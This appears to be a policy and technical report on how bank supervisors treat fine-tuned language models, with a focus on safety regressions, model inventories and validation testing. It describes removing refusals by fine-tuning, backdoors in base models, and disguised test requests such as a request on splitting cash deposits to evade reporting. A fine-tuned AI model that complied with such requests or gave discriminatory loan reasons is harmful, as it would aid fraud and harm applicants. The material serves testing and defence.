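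Lending law applies whatever kind of model a bank uses. In American Banker's *Regulators say they have the tools to address AI risks*, Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said that examiners are "technology agnostic" about discrimination and that AI used in lending decisions must be explainable. But banks can no longer rely on the OCC's 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models, which had an appendix on safety, soundness and compliance. The OCC rescinded it in April, when it issued its version of the new guidance.

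### A model that answers customers

SR 26-2 does not cover the complaints-desk model, both because its output is text and because the model is generative. If the bank connects the model to a credit score, SR 26-2 still covers the score but not the part that writes to customers.

The bank is still responsible for what its chatbot tells people. The agencies' power to act against unlawful or unsafe conduct comes from statutes, so they still have it even though their guidance document leaves out chatbots. Some years earlier, at a symposium on AI and fair housing covered by the ABA Banking Journal, federal officials stressed that banks are responsible for how they use AI even when another company supplies it. The officials also said that they already had the authority to regulate AI.

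A bank that misleads a customer about a refund may break consumer protection law, whether the cause was a careless employee or a badly fine-tuned model. But that law doesn't require the bank to compare the fine-tuned model's refusal rate with the base model's before release. The bank has to work out for itself that the test would help prevent harm, and the model's owner, who sees that the model now writes better letters, may never realize the test is needed.

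### A firm that is not a bank

Most firms that fine-tune open-weight models are not banks. The agencies addressed SR 26-2 to the banking organizations they supervise, so it places no duties on a hospital group, a software company or the maker of a school chatbot, regardless of the firm's size or the model's risk.

The guidance can affect a software company indirectly, through the banks it sells to. If the company sells a bank a fine-tuned model that predicts fraud, the bank should validate the model and will probably ask the company for its test results. If the company sells a chatbot instead, the passage on suppliers doesn't apply, because the guidance excludes generative AI, but the bank may still ask questions under its general rules for suppliers. None of this applies to a firm with no bank customers. Such a firm could adopt the banks' procedures voluntarily, as Nagaraj and Lee's argument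 would support, but no bank examiner would check its work.

### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) gives examiners a framework they can use on the models that SR 26-2 excludes. Published on November 4 as Bulletin 2026-54, seven months after the exclusion, it is for evaluating how banks use AI in ordinary business, including credit decisions and customer service.

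The title of the OCC's framework is misleading to anyone who knows the usual meaning of superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than people. On September 29, President Trump signed an executive order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The order gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. The OCC published its framework before that deadline, so it relied on the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence and added the "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities" of the technology. Since a compliance officer cannot test a model for promise, the practical course is to read "super intelligence" as "AI" throughout.

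The OCC says in a footnote that the principles in its April guidance apply to AI that is neither generative nor agentic, and that the new framework is "more applicable" to generative or agentic AI. The framework therefore brings the complaints-desk model and the loan-scoring model that writes its answer as text back within the scope of what examiners review.

The framework has 16 components, one of which concerns model risk management. As Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarizes it, some principles of model risk management may be instructive for developing, validating, governing and monitoring these systems. But a bank may adapt how much of this work it does, how often it does it, and how independent the staff doing it are. These choices may depend on the harm a failure could cause, how fast the model changes, whether it gives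 different answers to the same question, and how far the bank relies on models from outside suppliers. For example, a bank could test a fine-tuned model more often than a credit-scoring model, or let the model's developers do some of the testing.

Risk depends mainly on a system's consequences, how much the bank lets it do by itself, and how closely people oversee it. For example, the OCC says a simple rules-based program with authority to start payments could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafts. By the same reasoning, the complaints-desk model poses less risk if an employee reads every letter before it goes out than if the model replies to customers directly.

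Two of the suggestions apply directly to safety regressions. Before deployment and after a material change, a bank may document what a system is designed to do and what it is *not* designed to do. The list of unintended uses would give validators a starting point for choosing harmful requests to test. Monitoring may cover rare events that could cause serious harm, as well as average performance. Requests for help with forged payslips are rare at a complaints desk, so average performance could look excellent even if the model complied with every one.

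The framework uses "may" and "could" in these passages because it sets no expectations for banks. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that banks are not expected to use the framework even to assess themselves. They also don't have to treat AI as a separate category of risk. The framework is still useful to anyone awaiting an examination because it lists what examiners may consider, and Morrison Foerster recommend it to their clients as an insight into examiners' thinking.

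The framework guides only the OCC's examiners. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, many of them small (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). In September their umbrella group published its own set of questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. Examiners may therefore ask a small state-chartered bank detailed questions about its chatbot, even though SR 26-2 covers neither the bank nor the chatbot.

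In April the three federal agencies also promised to issue a public request for information on model risk management "in the near future", with particular attention to generative and agentic AI. The request appears not to have come out by early December 2026. The November framework does not replace it, because the OCC issued that framework alone and did not use it to put the agencies' questions to the public. The OCC does say it will update the text in response to feedback.

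### Britain, Canada and Singapore

Supervisors in other countries have included generative AI in their rules for banks. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, set out its expectations in a statement, SS1/23, in force since May 2024. Its definition of a model resembles the American one but allows qualitative as well as quantitative output, so it covers a model that writes letters. SS1/23 applies to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need, which leaves out many smaller banks. A large British bank would have to consider both the loan scorer and the complaints-desk model under the same principles, which include independent validation.

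Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions goes further in Guideline E-23, published in September 2025 and effective in May 2027. The guideline's definition of a model expressly includes AI and machine-learning methods, and requires only that a model turn input data into results. The guideline covers insurers and other federally regulated financial institutions as well as banks. It has no equivalent of the $30 billion threshold. Instead, the regulator asks each institution to match its controls to its risks.

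The Monetary Authority of Singapore addresses AI separately. In December 2024 it published observations from its review of how banks manage the risks of AI models, including a discussion of generative AI. In November 2025 it proposed guidelines on AI risk for all financial institutions, covering generative AI and AI agents. Breaking its guidelines is not an offense, but the authority considers an institution's compliance when it judges how risky the institution is. US agencies promise not to consider compliance with SR 26-2 in this way.

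None of these texts specifies a drop in refusal rate, or any other measure of safety regression, that would require a bank to reject a fine-tuned model. They do settle whether the bank's validators should review the model at all, a question American banks must largely decide for themselves.

### The European Union's test for modified models

The EU's AI Act applies to firms of every kind, including hospital groups and software companies. It places duties on the provider of a "general-purpose AI model", roughly what others call a foundation model. A firm that modifies someone else's model can become a provider too. In guidelines of July 2025, the European Commission proposed that a firm becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The firm's duties then cover only the modification, and include documenting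 the change and the new training data.

Ordinary fine-tuning falls far below this threshold. The computing power needed to train a given model is roughly proportional to the number of training tokens. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, so a firm would have to train it on about 5 trillion more to reach the threshold. If the bank fine-tunes the model on 5,000 complaint letters of 500 tokens each, with three passes through the letters, the total is 7.5 million tokens, about 1/670,000 of the 5 trillion required.

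The Commission's threshold measures how much compute a firm uses to modify a model, which is a poor guide to how the change affects safety behavior. A firm that fine-tuned an open-weight model on ten harmful examples to remove its refusals, as Qi and colleagues did with GPT-3.5 Turbo, would stay far below the threshold, so it would not become the provider of the modified model.

Other parts of the Act depend on what a system is for. Assessing the creditworthiness of individuals is a "high-risk" use, so a bank that builds its own loan scorer from an open-weight model takes on the duties of a high-risk system's provider once those duties apply, however little computing power it used. These duties include risk management, testing and human oversight. A general customer-service chatbot is normally not high-risk, and the Act mainly requires that people know they are dealing with a machine. The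 bank would therefore have few specific duties for the complaints-desk model in the EU as well, at least under this law.

### The dispute over extending the guidance

American supervisors defend the exclusion mainly by pointing to the speed of change. In her May speech *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System*, Bowman (2026), the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said AI tools were evolving rapidly, and much earlier than many had expected. Her example was Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at exploiting software flaws. She concluded that supervision must keep pace, according to PYMNTS's *Fed Prepares New Playbook to Support Bank AI Adoption*. Detailed rules could become outdated quickly. If the agencies had written tests in 2023 around the models that Qi and colleagues used, those tests would now cover obsolete products.

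The American Bankers Association welcomed SR 26-2 for making room for responsible innovation, according to an opinion piece in American Banker. The piece argues that SR 11-7 was designed for statistical models that always give the same output for the same input, and that uncertainty about how to apply it to language models was slowing their careful use. It supports removing a framework that does not fit, but considers it dangerous not to replace it. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (Stanley, 2026) likewise accepts that regulators consider definitive guidance impractical for now, but insists that banks must still address the risks.

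Patrick Harker, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia until 2025, is more confident about the existing tools. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argues that examiners can already use some of them to make sure banks' AI systems operate safely. He wrote in September, before the OCC published its framework. State attorneys general want more than examiners' discretion. Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, reports that they asked Congress to do the opposite of what federal agencies did this year, which was to place agentic AI outside their guidance.

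The speed at which generative AI changes is a good reason not to fix a list of tests in a document that may last 15 years, as SR 11-7 did. It is a weaker reason to leave out the basic duties to keep track of a bank's models and have them tested independently. Those duties do not depend on how a model works, and staff at Wells Fargo had adapted them to language models by 2025. The British and Canadian definitions show that supervisors can include generative AI without prescribing tests for it. The problem of fine-tuning is also not particularly new, since researchers were already measuring it in 2023.

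The bankers are right that some of the older method doesn't transfer. Outcomes analysis is one example, because the bank may never see what follows from a chatbot's answer to a request for a forged payslip. An extended SR 26-2 would have to specify what banks should measure instead, or state that there is no agreed measure.

Extending the guidance would also change less than either side implies, because examiners would not criticize a bank merely for ignoring the extended version. In October, Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reported that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wanted regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to criticize banks. That would affect the force of supervision more than its scope. Her concern was risks that AI makes worse, but the change would also matter for fine-tuned models, because an examiner who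 found an untested chatbot could more easily insist that the bank test it.

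## Recording each fine-tuned version in a model inventory

Validators can test only the models they know about, and they find most of them through the model inventory. The entry for a credit scoring model is fairly easy to write because the model is one piece of software with one purpose, and the bank may leave it unchanged for a year. A fine-tuned language model has several parts, which different people can change at different times. The bank has to decide what to record about those parts and which changes require a new test.

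### What the entry should contain

In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies describe an inventory as common industry practice and let each bank decide most of what it contains. An effective inventory holds enough information to understand the risk of each model and of all the models together. The OCC's November framework is more specific about AI. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, a bank's inventory may link an AI system's permitted uses to its owner, its provenance (where the model and its data came from), how much the system can do by itself, and how the bank monitors it.

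For the complaints-desk model, an entry might look like this, with invented details.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Base model and exact version | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from Meta's own page, with download date and file hash |
| Training data and origin | 5,000 letters from the complaints archive, 2023–2025, chosen by the complaints team |
| Adapter | LoRA, with file hash, training date and settings; trained from the base model |
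| System prompt | Version 14, full text stored |
| Filters | On for customers' requests, off for the model's answers |
| Permitted use | Drafting replies for staff to check; no direct contact with customers |
| Owner | Head of complaints |
| Last safety result | 3 November 2026: refused 94% of 500 harmful requests; base model refused 98% |

A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and it changes if anyone alters even one number in the file. The system prompt contains the bank's standing instructions to the model. Filters are separate programs that block some requests or answers.

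The exact version of the starting model matters because "Llama 3.1 8B" can mean either Meta's safety-trained model or the one without safety training. A one-line inventory entry for UltraMedical would have shown which one it started from.

The prompt and filters belong in the entry because a safety result holds only for the combination the bank tested. Deleting a sentence from the system prompt to shorten replies may change how often the model refuses, even though the weights stay the same. The entry should also show the base model's score beside the safety result. A refusal rate of 94% would be good if the base model scored 93%, but worrying if it scored 99.5%.

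### Tracing a downloaded model to its base

The bank's engineers can fill in the first field quickly if they download Meta's own release. But Han and Takahashi describe organizations that increasingly load other people's fine-tuned models without having the original training recipe, and public records of where those models came from are poor.

Hugging Face held about 2.9 million model repositories by July 2026. Its field for naming a model's parent is optional, and nobody verifies the entries. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, cite a measurement by Horwitz and colleagues that more than 60% of the models there document no parent. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, examined 317,133 language models. The license field and the field for how the parent was adapted were each empty for more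 than half of them. *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (2026) had to combine several sources of metadata to map which models descend from which, because a single field was often incomplete.

A bank could start by refusing poorly documented models. When Han and Takahashi chose models for their audit, they had a language model check each description for the task, the training method, the dataset and any notes on safety. A bank could reasonably require the same four items for any model its staff download.

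Researchers have developed ways to infer a model's origin. Ajibode and colleagues use the configuration file, which lists the settings needed to load the model. Makers of derivatives tend to drop generic settings and add task-specific ones, so a classifier can use the file and the model's tags to guess how the maker adapted it. These guesses raised the number of derivation chains with a known method at each step from 31,795 to 131,788. But the classifier always gives an answer, even with little evidence, so a bank should check its answers before relying on them.

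The weights themselves are better evidence of a model's parent. *Economies of Open Intelligence* counts a model as derived only if it starts from another model's weights, and not if it merely copies the design. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool reads numbers from the same positions in two models and calculates the cosine between the two lists, *x* and *y*:

cos(*x*, *y*) = *x* · *y* / (‖*x*‖ ‖*y*‖)

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights so little that a tool that compares weights gives a derivative and its parent a similarity score close to 1, while independently trained models score close to 0. A compressed copy of Mistral-7B, for example, scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. A check takes about two minutes and reads 100 to 300 megabytes, instead of the 15 gigabytes of a full download. In a test on 15 public models with well-documented origins,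 the tool identified the right parent in all 13 cases where there was one to find and made no false matches in 107 other comparisons.

Some public models are blends, which their makers produce by averaging the weights of several others. Suppose *y* is a blend of two fine-tuned versions, *x*₁ and *x*₂, of the same base *b*. Then

*y* − *b* ≈ *α*₁(*x*₁ − *b*) + *α*₂(*x*₂ − *b*)

where *α*₁ and *α*₂ are the shares of each version in the blend. The two versions are nearly identical to each other, so a direct comparison can't separate their contributions. Subtracting the base leaves only what each round of fine-tuning changed, and those changes usually have little in common. For one public blend, this method recovered the shares to within 0.011 of the published figures. A bank would want to know if one ingredient was a model whose maker had deliberately removed its refusals.

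The tool compares a model only with the 37 bases in its database, and someone can disguise the weights to hide a model's origin. It can't detect distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on another model's answers, because no weights pass between the two. It also can't always distinguish close relatives, such as versions 0.1 and 0.3 of Mistral-7B. If it had the same trouble with a safety-trained model and its sibling without safety training, the bank would still not know whether the derivative was built on the safety-trained one. Starting from the original developer's release is much easier than reconstructing how a stranger made a derivative.

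### Counting versions

Even with perfect records of origin, a bank has to decide how to count its models. Suppose it downloads one base model for 12 business lines, and each line trains four adapters. The complaints desk might have separate adapters for letters, emails, call summaries and case notes. If the bank retrains every adapter monthly, it produces 12 × 4 × 12 = 576 versions a year.

A single entry for the base model would take the least work, but one safety result would have to cover 48 adapters that different teams trained on different data. Twelve entries, one for each business line, would give each entry a clear owner. But the four adapters in a line would still share a result, so a bad adapter could go unnoticed among three good ones. Recording every version separately would add 576 entries a year, and after a few years an auditor would have to search thousands of nearly identical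 records.

The most practical choice is probably 48 entries, one for each adapter, with a log of monthly versions inside each. Each log line needs only the date, the file hash, what changed and the test result. If two business lines use the same adapter with different system prompts or for different purposes, each use needs its own entry. SR 26-2 similarly recommends considering further analysis when a bank extends a model beyond its original application.

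The base model should also have an entry, linked to all 48 adapters. The agencies want banks to assess aggregate risk, including risk from data or methods that several models share. If researchers find a backdoor in the base model, the bank can identify every affected adapter in one search.

### Which changes are material

A material change is one large enough to require a new validation. SR 26-2 lets the timing of validation vary with the frequency and scope of changes, and leaves the bank to decide which changes are material. A bank could count every retraining as material, or only a new source of data, or only a new version of the base model.

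The amount of validation work each rule creates depends on how often such changes happen. Assume each adapter gets a new data source twice a year and the bank moves to a new base version once a year. Brown and colleagues put the time to validate a bank model at four to eight weeks, so a team that works 48 weeks a year can complete six to 12 validations.

| Material change | Validations a year | Teams needed | What the rule misses |
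|---|---|---|---|
| Every retraining | 576 | 48–96 | Changes to prompts and filters |
| Any new data source | 96 | 8–16 | New base versions, and changes within a familiar source |
| Any new base version | 48 | 4–8 | All retraining between base versions |

The ratios in the table are more reliable than the totals, because the estimate of four to eight weeks dates from 2015 and a bank can automate much of a language model's testing. Even so, no bank is likely to pay for a full validation of every monthly version.

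The data-source rule reflects the large effects that the choice of training data had in the experiments, but it doesn't cover new data from the same source. In Roh and colleagues' audio experiments, even random selections from the same harmless questions had very different effects. A bank that retrains on this month's letters instead of last month's therefore can't assume that the model's safety behavior is unchanged. The base-version rule would take even less work, but it would leave up to a year of such changes unexamined and send all 48 adapters to the validators at once.

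A combination of rules would work better than any single one. Every version gets a short automated safety test, and a full validation follows if the data source, base model or permitted use changes, or if the short test shows a clear loss of safety. Some events after release should also trigger a retest, even if the bank has changed nothing. Under the same assumptions, new sources and base versions alone would lead to at most 144 full validations a year, which would still require 12 to 24 teams. The bank could reduce the work by retraining quarterly, which would cut the number of versions from 576 to 192. A business line that has to pay for its own tests may find that it doesn't need a new adapter every month.

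Comparing each version with the base model lets the bank detect gradual changes that comparisons with the previous version can miss. Suppose engineers start each month's training from the previous month's adapter, and the refusal rate drops by one percentage point each time. If the bank compares each version only with the one before and investigates drops of two points or more, it will never investigate, even though the refusal rate falls 12 points in a year. Because small drops can add up this way, the inventory entry should also record whether training started from the base model or an earlier adapter.

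### Why financial ranking can miss a regression

Banks sort models into tiers and test the higher tiers more thoroughly. SR 26-2 bases this ranking on a model's materiality, which depends on its exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output matters to business decisions, which a bank can measure by the size of the portfolio that depends on it. As for purpose, models that help meet regulatory requirements or manage financial risk generally rank higher.

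A model that prices $20 billion of mortgages ranks high on both portfolio size and purpose. An assistant that helps employees draft emails and find the expenses policy has no portfolio and no regulatory purpose, so the bank can reasonably call it immaterial. Under SR 26-2, the bank may then only need to list it in the inventory, monitor its performance and watch for conditions that could make it material.

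Suppose that fine-tuning has lowered this assistant's refusal rate from 98% to 40%. Employees are happy with it because it writes good emails, so performance monitoring shows nothing wrong. But if one of them asked how to split cash deposits to avoid a report to the authorities, it would probably explain. Under the guidance, banks also consider a model's "inherent risk", such as its complexity and the quality of its inputs, but they weigh that risk in the context of materiality, so the assistant is likely to stay in the low tier. The bank would learn about the regression only by testing for it, which it has little reason to do for a low-tier model.

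The OCC's framework for examiners uses broader criteria. Morrison Foerster's list includes whether people can reverse a decision, how sensitive the data are and what the system has permission to do. These criteria would raise the rank of an assistant that can open customer files, but that assistant closely resembles the OCC's example of a lower-risk use.

That view has merit, because an employee who wants to launder money can find instructions elsewhere, and validators who spend a month on every drafting tool have less time for mortgage models. But a bank can still run the short safety test before it assigns a tier. It could then give the model two ranks, one based on financial materiality and the other on the test result, the number of people who can use the model and the data it can reach, and apply the higher one.

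### The Wells Fargo loan-modification error

A bank can also underestimate a tool that makes important decisions. Wells Fargo used software to help decide whether struggling homeowners qualified for a loan modification, which changes a mortgage's terms so that the borrower can avoid foreclosure. The software overstated the attorneys' fees that went into the decision. The bank disclosed in its *Form 10-Q* (2018), a quarterly report to investors, that it had wrongly denied or failed to offer a modification or repayment plan to about 870 customers and had completed foreclosures on about 545 of them. The errors affected accounts in foreclosure between March 2010 and April 2018. The bank never charged customers the overstated fees, so the harm came entirely from the decisions.

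The later official count is higher. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Consent Order* (2022) found that the bank was paying about $77.2 million to some 3,200 accounts, or roughly $24,000 each. This count covers all accounts with incorrect outcomes from the error, including wrongful foreclosures, so it may include borrowers outside the bank's narrower 2018 count.

Wells Fargo had an early chance to stop the harm. The CFPB found that the bank learned of the problem in late 2013 but concluded after a review that it did not affect borrowers' chances of a modification. The bank still tried to correct the calculation, then determined in March 2018 that the correction had not worked. The borrowers' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (Gibbs Law Group, 2019) alleges that Wells Fargo failed to test the tool adequately for at least eight years, despite promising regulators in 2011 to introduce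 such testing. The bank accepted the CFPB's order without admitting or denying its findings on the error.

It is not publicly known whether Wells Fargo treated the tool as a model. The OCC's *Consent Order* (2021), which concerns wider failings in the bank's loan modifications, describes the tools as "applications and end-user computing tools". The second term usually means spreadsheets and small programs that business staff maintain themselves. The OCC also ordered independent oversight of both models and loan-modification tools, but the order does not show whether this tool was in the bank's model inventory.

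The tool's origin is disputed. One lawsuit, covered in The Real Deal's *Wells Fargo sued over software error* (2021), attributes it to a supplier, Black Knight, and places the error in an estimate of whether modifying a loan would be more profitable than foreclosing. Another, described in *Class action lawsuit argues Wells Fargo needs to do more for consumers*, alleges that Wells Fargo developed its own software. An estimate that includes the chance of a second default would fit the 2011 definition of a model fairly well, but a formula that adds up legal fees looks like simple arithmetic. A bank could therefore have validated the statistical part and still missed the error in the fees.

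The OCC's order required Wells Fargo to analyze the risk of errors before changing a tool, and to test afterward whether the change had worked as intended. The agency ended the order in March 2025, as Wells Fargo (2025) announced. A bank that retrains its complaints-desk model to fix a fault should take both steps, because the new training may leave the fault in place or weaken refusals that worked before.

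A bank uses its model inventory to assign validators, so independent staff will probably never test an adapter that is missing from the inventory or listed in the lowest tier. An inventory cannot detect a safety regression, though, and listing the Wells Fargo tool as a model would not have corrected the fees.

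## Choosing the tests for independent validation

Once the complaints-desk adapter is in the inventory, the bank can assign validators, who must decide what to test. Under SR 26-2, validators evaluate whether a model performs as expected. The head of complaints expects good letters, so validators could follow the guidance by grading several hundred letters without ever sending the model a harmful request.

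### The three parts of validation

Validators check the conceptual soundness of a credit score by comparing its design with what lenders know about borrowers. If the score improves when an applicant misses more payments, they can usually trace the fault to a variable or a line of code. They have no comparable theory from economics or statistics to explain a language model's behavior, such as why a model with eight billion weights should refuse to help forge a payslip.

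When a model's theory is impractical to evaluate, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies suggest in SR 26-2 using interpretability measures, which examine how a model arrives at its output, or benchmarking against other models. Interpretability is not yet reliable enough to support an approval. For example, Han and Takahashi measured how far fine-tuning had turned each model's refusal direction, and this predicted deterioration only weakly. Benchmarking is more promising because the base model is an obvious benchmark for every fine-tuned model.

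Validators can also review the developers' choices. Bhattacharyya and colleagues want developers to justify their training settings and prompts, and validators to check the quality of the example answers. Validators could check the examples for safety at the same time, by counting the refusals and looking for old letters that misled customers. They could still miss a regression, since harmless-looking examples did some of the worst damage in the experiments.

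Outcomes analysis is harder to adapt, because no later event shows whether an answer was safe. If the complaints-desk model tells a customer how to hide debts from a lender, the bank will probably never learn whether he did it, and the answer was unsafe even if he didn't. Validators have to judge the answer itself against a standard they wrote beforehand, and their judgment can be wrong.

Stress testing at banks is a better precedent. Nagaraj and Lee contrast ordinary validation, which checks whether a model is accurate on average, with stress tests of severe conditions that a bank has not recently seen. Harmful requests are similarly rare at a complaints desk, so validators have to write them. They can also borrow the reverse stress test, which starts from a failure and works back to its possible causes. For example, they could suppose that the model coaches a customer in mortgage fraud,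 then search for prompts that make it do so.

Before release, validators review the plan for ongoing monitoring, including its measures and thresholds. For a fine-tuned model, they should also store the test prompts and both versions' answers so staff can compare later results against them.

All three parts depend on what the bank says the model is for. Under SR 26-2, banks assess outcomes against a model's objectives and business use, and the standard in SR 11-7 was much the same. If the developers' stated purpose is only "draft replies to complaints", a safety regression doesn't count as a failure to perform as expected. The bank can fix this by also requiring the model to refuse help with fraud at least as reliably as its base model, so that if it refuses less reliably after fine-tuning, that is an ordinary validation failure.

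### When the task score hides the loss

In *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) describe SafeTune, a software library for measuring and repairing safety regressions. In one case study, they fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors. Its score on a medical exam fell slightly, from 52.5% to 50.6%, but its refusal rate on HarmBench fell from 87.0% to 57.5%. A validator who tested only medical knowledge could have approved the model without detecting the drop in refusals.

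In the other case, which is closer to banking, the developers fine-tuned a credit-risk assistant on 1,035 loan decisions. They then tested it on general harmful requests and on adversarial prompts that tried to get it to reject applicants because of attributes such as sex or religion, which US fair-lending law forbids.

| Measure | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of loan decisions (score) | 0.341 | 0.524 |
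| Refusal of general harmful requests | 91.5% | 87.5% |
| Refusal of adversarial fair-lending prompts | 8.3% | 0% |
| Responses giving protected-attribute reasons | 66.7% | 95.8% |

The assistant became much better at its job, but its score on a general safety test fell by four points. A busy validator might accept that loss, and only the fair-lending prompts revealed the serious problem.

The assistant had refused very few of the fair-lending prompts to begin with, although Seth and colleagues call the result a collapse. Every percentage they report for fair lending and bias is a multiple of 1/24, so the test may have used only 24 prompts. In that case, refusals fell from two to none, and responses with protected-attribute reasons rose from 16 to 23 (96%). The second change is more convincing. The prompts were designed to cause failure, so the 96% does not estimate how often the assistant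 would discriminate in ordinary use.

This is also a single case, reported by the library's makers. Their company, Lexsi Labs, offers commercial licenses for the library and benefits if banks worry about regressions. The case study does not name the base model, so outsiders would struggle to repeat the test.

The base model was unfit for lending before anyone fine-tuned it, because it gave protected-attribute reasons in two-thirds of its responses to fair-lending prompts. Validators who compared only the two versions' refusal rates on these prompts would have seen a drop of eight points and might have blamed the fine-tuning. Validators therefore need a limit on how much worse the fine-tuned version may perform than its base, and another on how badly any version may perform.

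The library's makers also ran a broader experiment that applied one training recipe to four models, using up to five kinds of harmless data. They averaged refusal rates over seven public tests, and the average fell in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and data. Training on math lowered the average by at most 5.6 points. Training on computer code lowered it by 0.3 points for one model and 64.5 for another. Legal text lowered it by 28 and 36 points for the two Llama models trained on it.

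These losses are far larger than the roughly three points Paramkusham found on professional texts, even though Seth and colleagues used a learning rate a tenth of his. Part of the gap may come from the tests, because only theirs included disguised requests. The gap still weakens the case for expecting only a modest loss from ordinary business data.

The choice of public test can reverse a validator's conclusion. After medical training, Llama-3.1-8B refused 79.5% of the requests in HarmBench but only 22.1% of those in AdvBench. The software that scored the AdvBench answers looked for typical opening phrases of a refusal. The same method misled Paramkusham when a model used curly apostrophes, so some of the 57-point difference may be a scoring error. Validators who see such a gap should read the answers before deciding which score to trust.

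### Evaluating the bank's own adjustment

SR 26-2's advice to document, justify and evaluate changes to a supplier's model applies directly to a loan scorer that returns only a number. A bank can voluntarily do the same for the complaints-desk model, which the guidance excludes.

The inventory entry covers most of the documentation. To justify the adjustment, developers should explain why they fine-tuned the model when a better prompt or retrieval might have produced acceptable letters without changing the weights. Bhattacharyya and colleagues similarly want validators to consider simpler methods that could do the same job.

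Evaluating the adjustment is the demanding part, because validators need to test both the base model and the fine-tuned version to measure the difference between them. The agencies' advice can therefore be read as calling for a before-and-after comparison, although the agencies don't say so and don't mention safety behavior.

The agencies also want banks to understand the design, development data and performance of a supplier's model. But the developer of an open-weight model may have no contract with the bank and no duty to answer its questions. Bhattacharyya and colleagues note that developers usually share few details and that a bank can't realistically test the integrity of the enormous training data. They recommend reviewing the published literature on the model, which is worth doing but leaves validators without several things they need.

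Validators don't know which harmful requests the base model's developer used in safety training. If those included public test sets, the model may refuse the test prompts because it has seen them, and refuse new ones less reliably. Validators can reduce this problem by writing their own prompts and keeping them private. They also can't inspect the training data for a planted backdoor, and testing may not reveal one because they would have to guess the trigger.

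An open-weight model has an advantage over one that a supplier runs on its own servers, because the bank can keep a copy of the base model and query it as often as it likes, and the supplier can't replace that copy overnight. This makes the first test in any plan fairly easy to run.

### Comparing the two versions

Validators should first send the same prompts to the base model and the fine-tuned version, using the same system prompt and settings, with all filters off. If only the weights differ, training must have caused any consistent change in the answers. This test needs little expert time, so if the fine-tuned version does much worse, validators can return it to its developers before anyone writes a legal test.

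The prompts should come from several public sets as well as the bank's private one, and validators should compare the results prompt by prompt. Suppose the base model refuses 940 of 1,000 harmful requests and the fine-tuned version refuses 935. The fine-tuned version may have stopped refusing 50 requests and started refusing 45 others. If most of the 50 concern money laundering, the bank has a problem that validators would miss by comparing only the totals.

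A model can also answer the same prompt differently each time. Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, who work at the Spanish bank BBVA and the insurer VidaCaixa, propose sending each prompt many times and recording how often each kind of answer appears. They compare two sets of frequencies, *p* and *q*, by their total variation distance:

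*D* = ½ Σ |*pᵢ* − *qᵢ*|

where *i* runs over the kinds of answer. Suppose the base model receives a request 20 times, refuses 18 times, helps once and gives one answer that does neither. The fine-tuned version refuses 13 times, helps five times and does neither twice. The distance is ½ × (0.25 + 0.20 + 0.05) = 0.25, so a quarter of the answers have moved from one kind to another. A model that became more cautious could produce the same distance, so validators also need the share of harmful answers, which here rose from 5% to 25%.

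Validators have to define the categories of answer before they start testing. In one of Garcia-Lorite and Merino's experiments, a Google model had to classify a borrower whose debt payments took 40% of his income. The prompt contained the rules, which made him a medium risk. In some answers, the model began with "High risk", explained the rules and then corrected itself to medium. If validators read only the first line, they count these answers as wrong, but if they read to the end, that version of the prompt scores 100%. In a safety test, reading only the first line can also make a bad answer look good, because a model may open with a refusal and then help.

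Some answers are neither refusals nor help. When Seth and colleagues asked their medical model how a nurse could remove controlled drugs without leaving a record, it repeated a stock sentence about regulatory requirements. A scorer that recognizes only refusals would count this as a safety failure, while one that checks only for harmful detail would count it as a pass. Such an answer is a sign that training has damaged the model, so validators should record it separately.

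### Tests written from the law

General test sets contain many requests about weapons, drugs and hacking, but a complaints desk is more likely to meet customers who want to mislead a lender or avoid being reported to the authorities. Some answers are also harmless from a general chatbot but a problem from a financial firm. *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues at Bloomberg, 2025) lists recommendations to buy or sell an investment among the risks for such firms. The list is for investment firms, so a retail bank would need its own.

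In *FinGuard*, Dou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) offer a method for building tests from regulatory documents. They used a large language model to extract the prohibited conduct from 3,120 documents from Chinese financial regulators. Software grouped similar items, and three senior financial experts revised the groups and added violations that the software had missed, resulting in 35 types of violation. For each type, the researchers generated requests that would break the rule, then rewrote many of them to disguise the intent.

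A US bank could apply the method to one rule. Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and federal law forbids customers to split deposits to avoid the report. In a direct test, a customer would ask how to divide $14,000 in cash so that the bank files no report. In a disguised version, a shop owner might say his accountant prefers several smaller deposits and ask which amounts "keep the paperwork down". The bank's lawyers should then check what a lawful reply would contain, because even experts disagree about borderline cases. The three experts who labeled the final *FinGuard* test set initially agreed on 86.9% of the labels.

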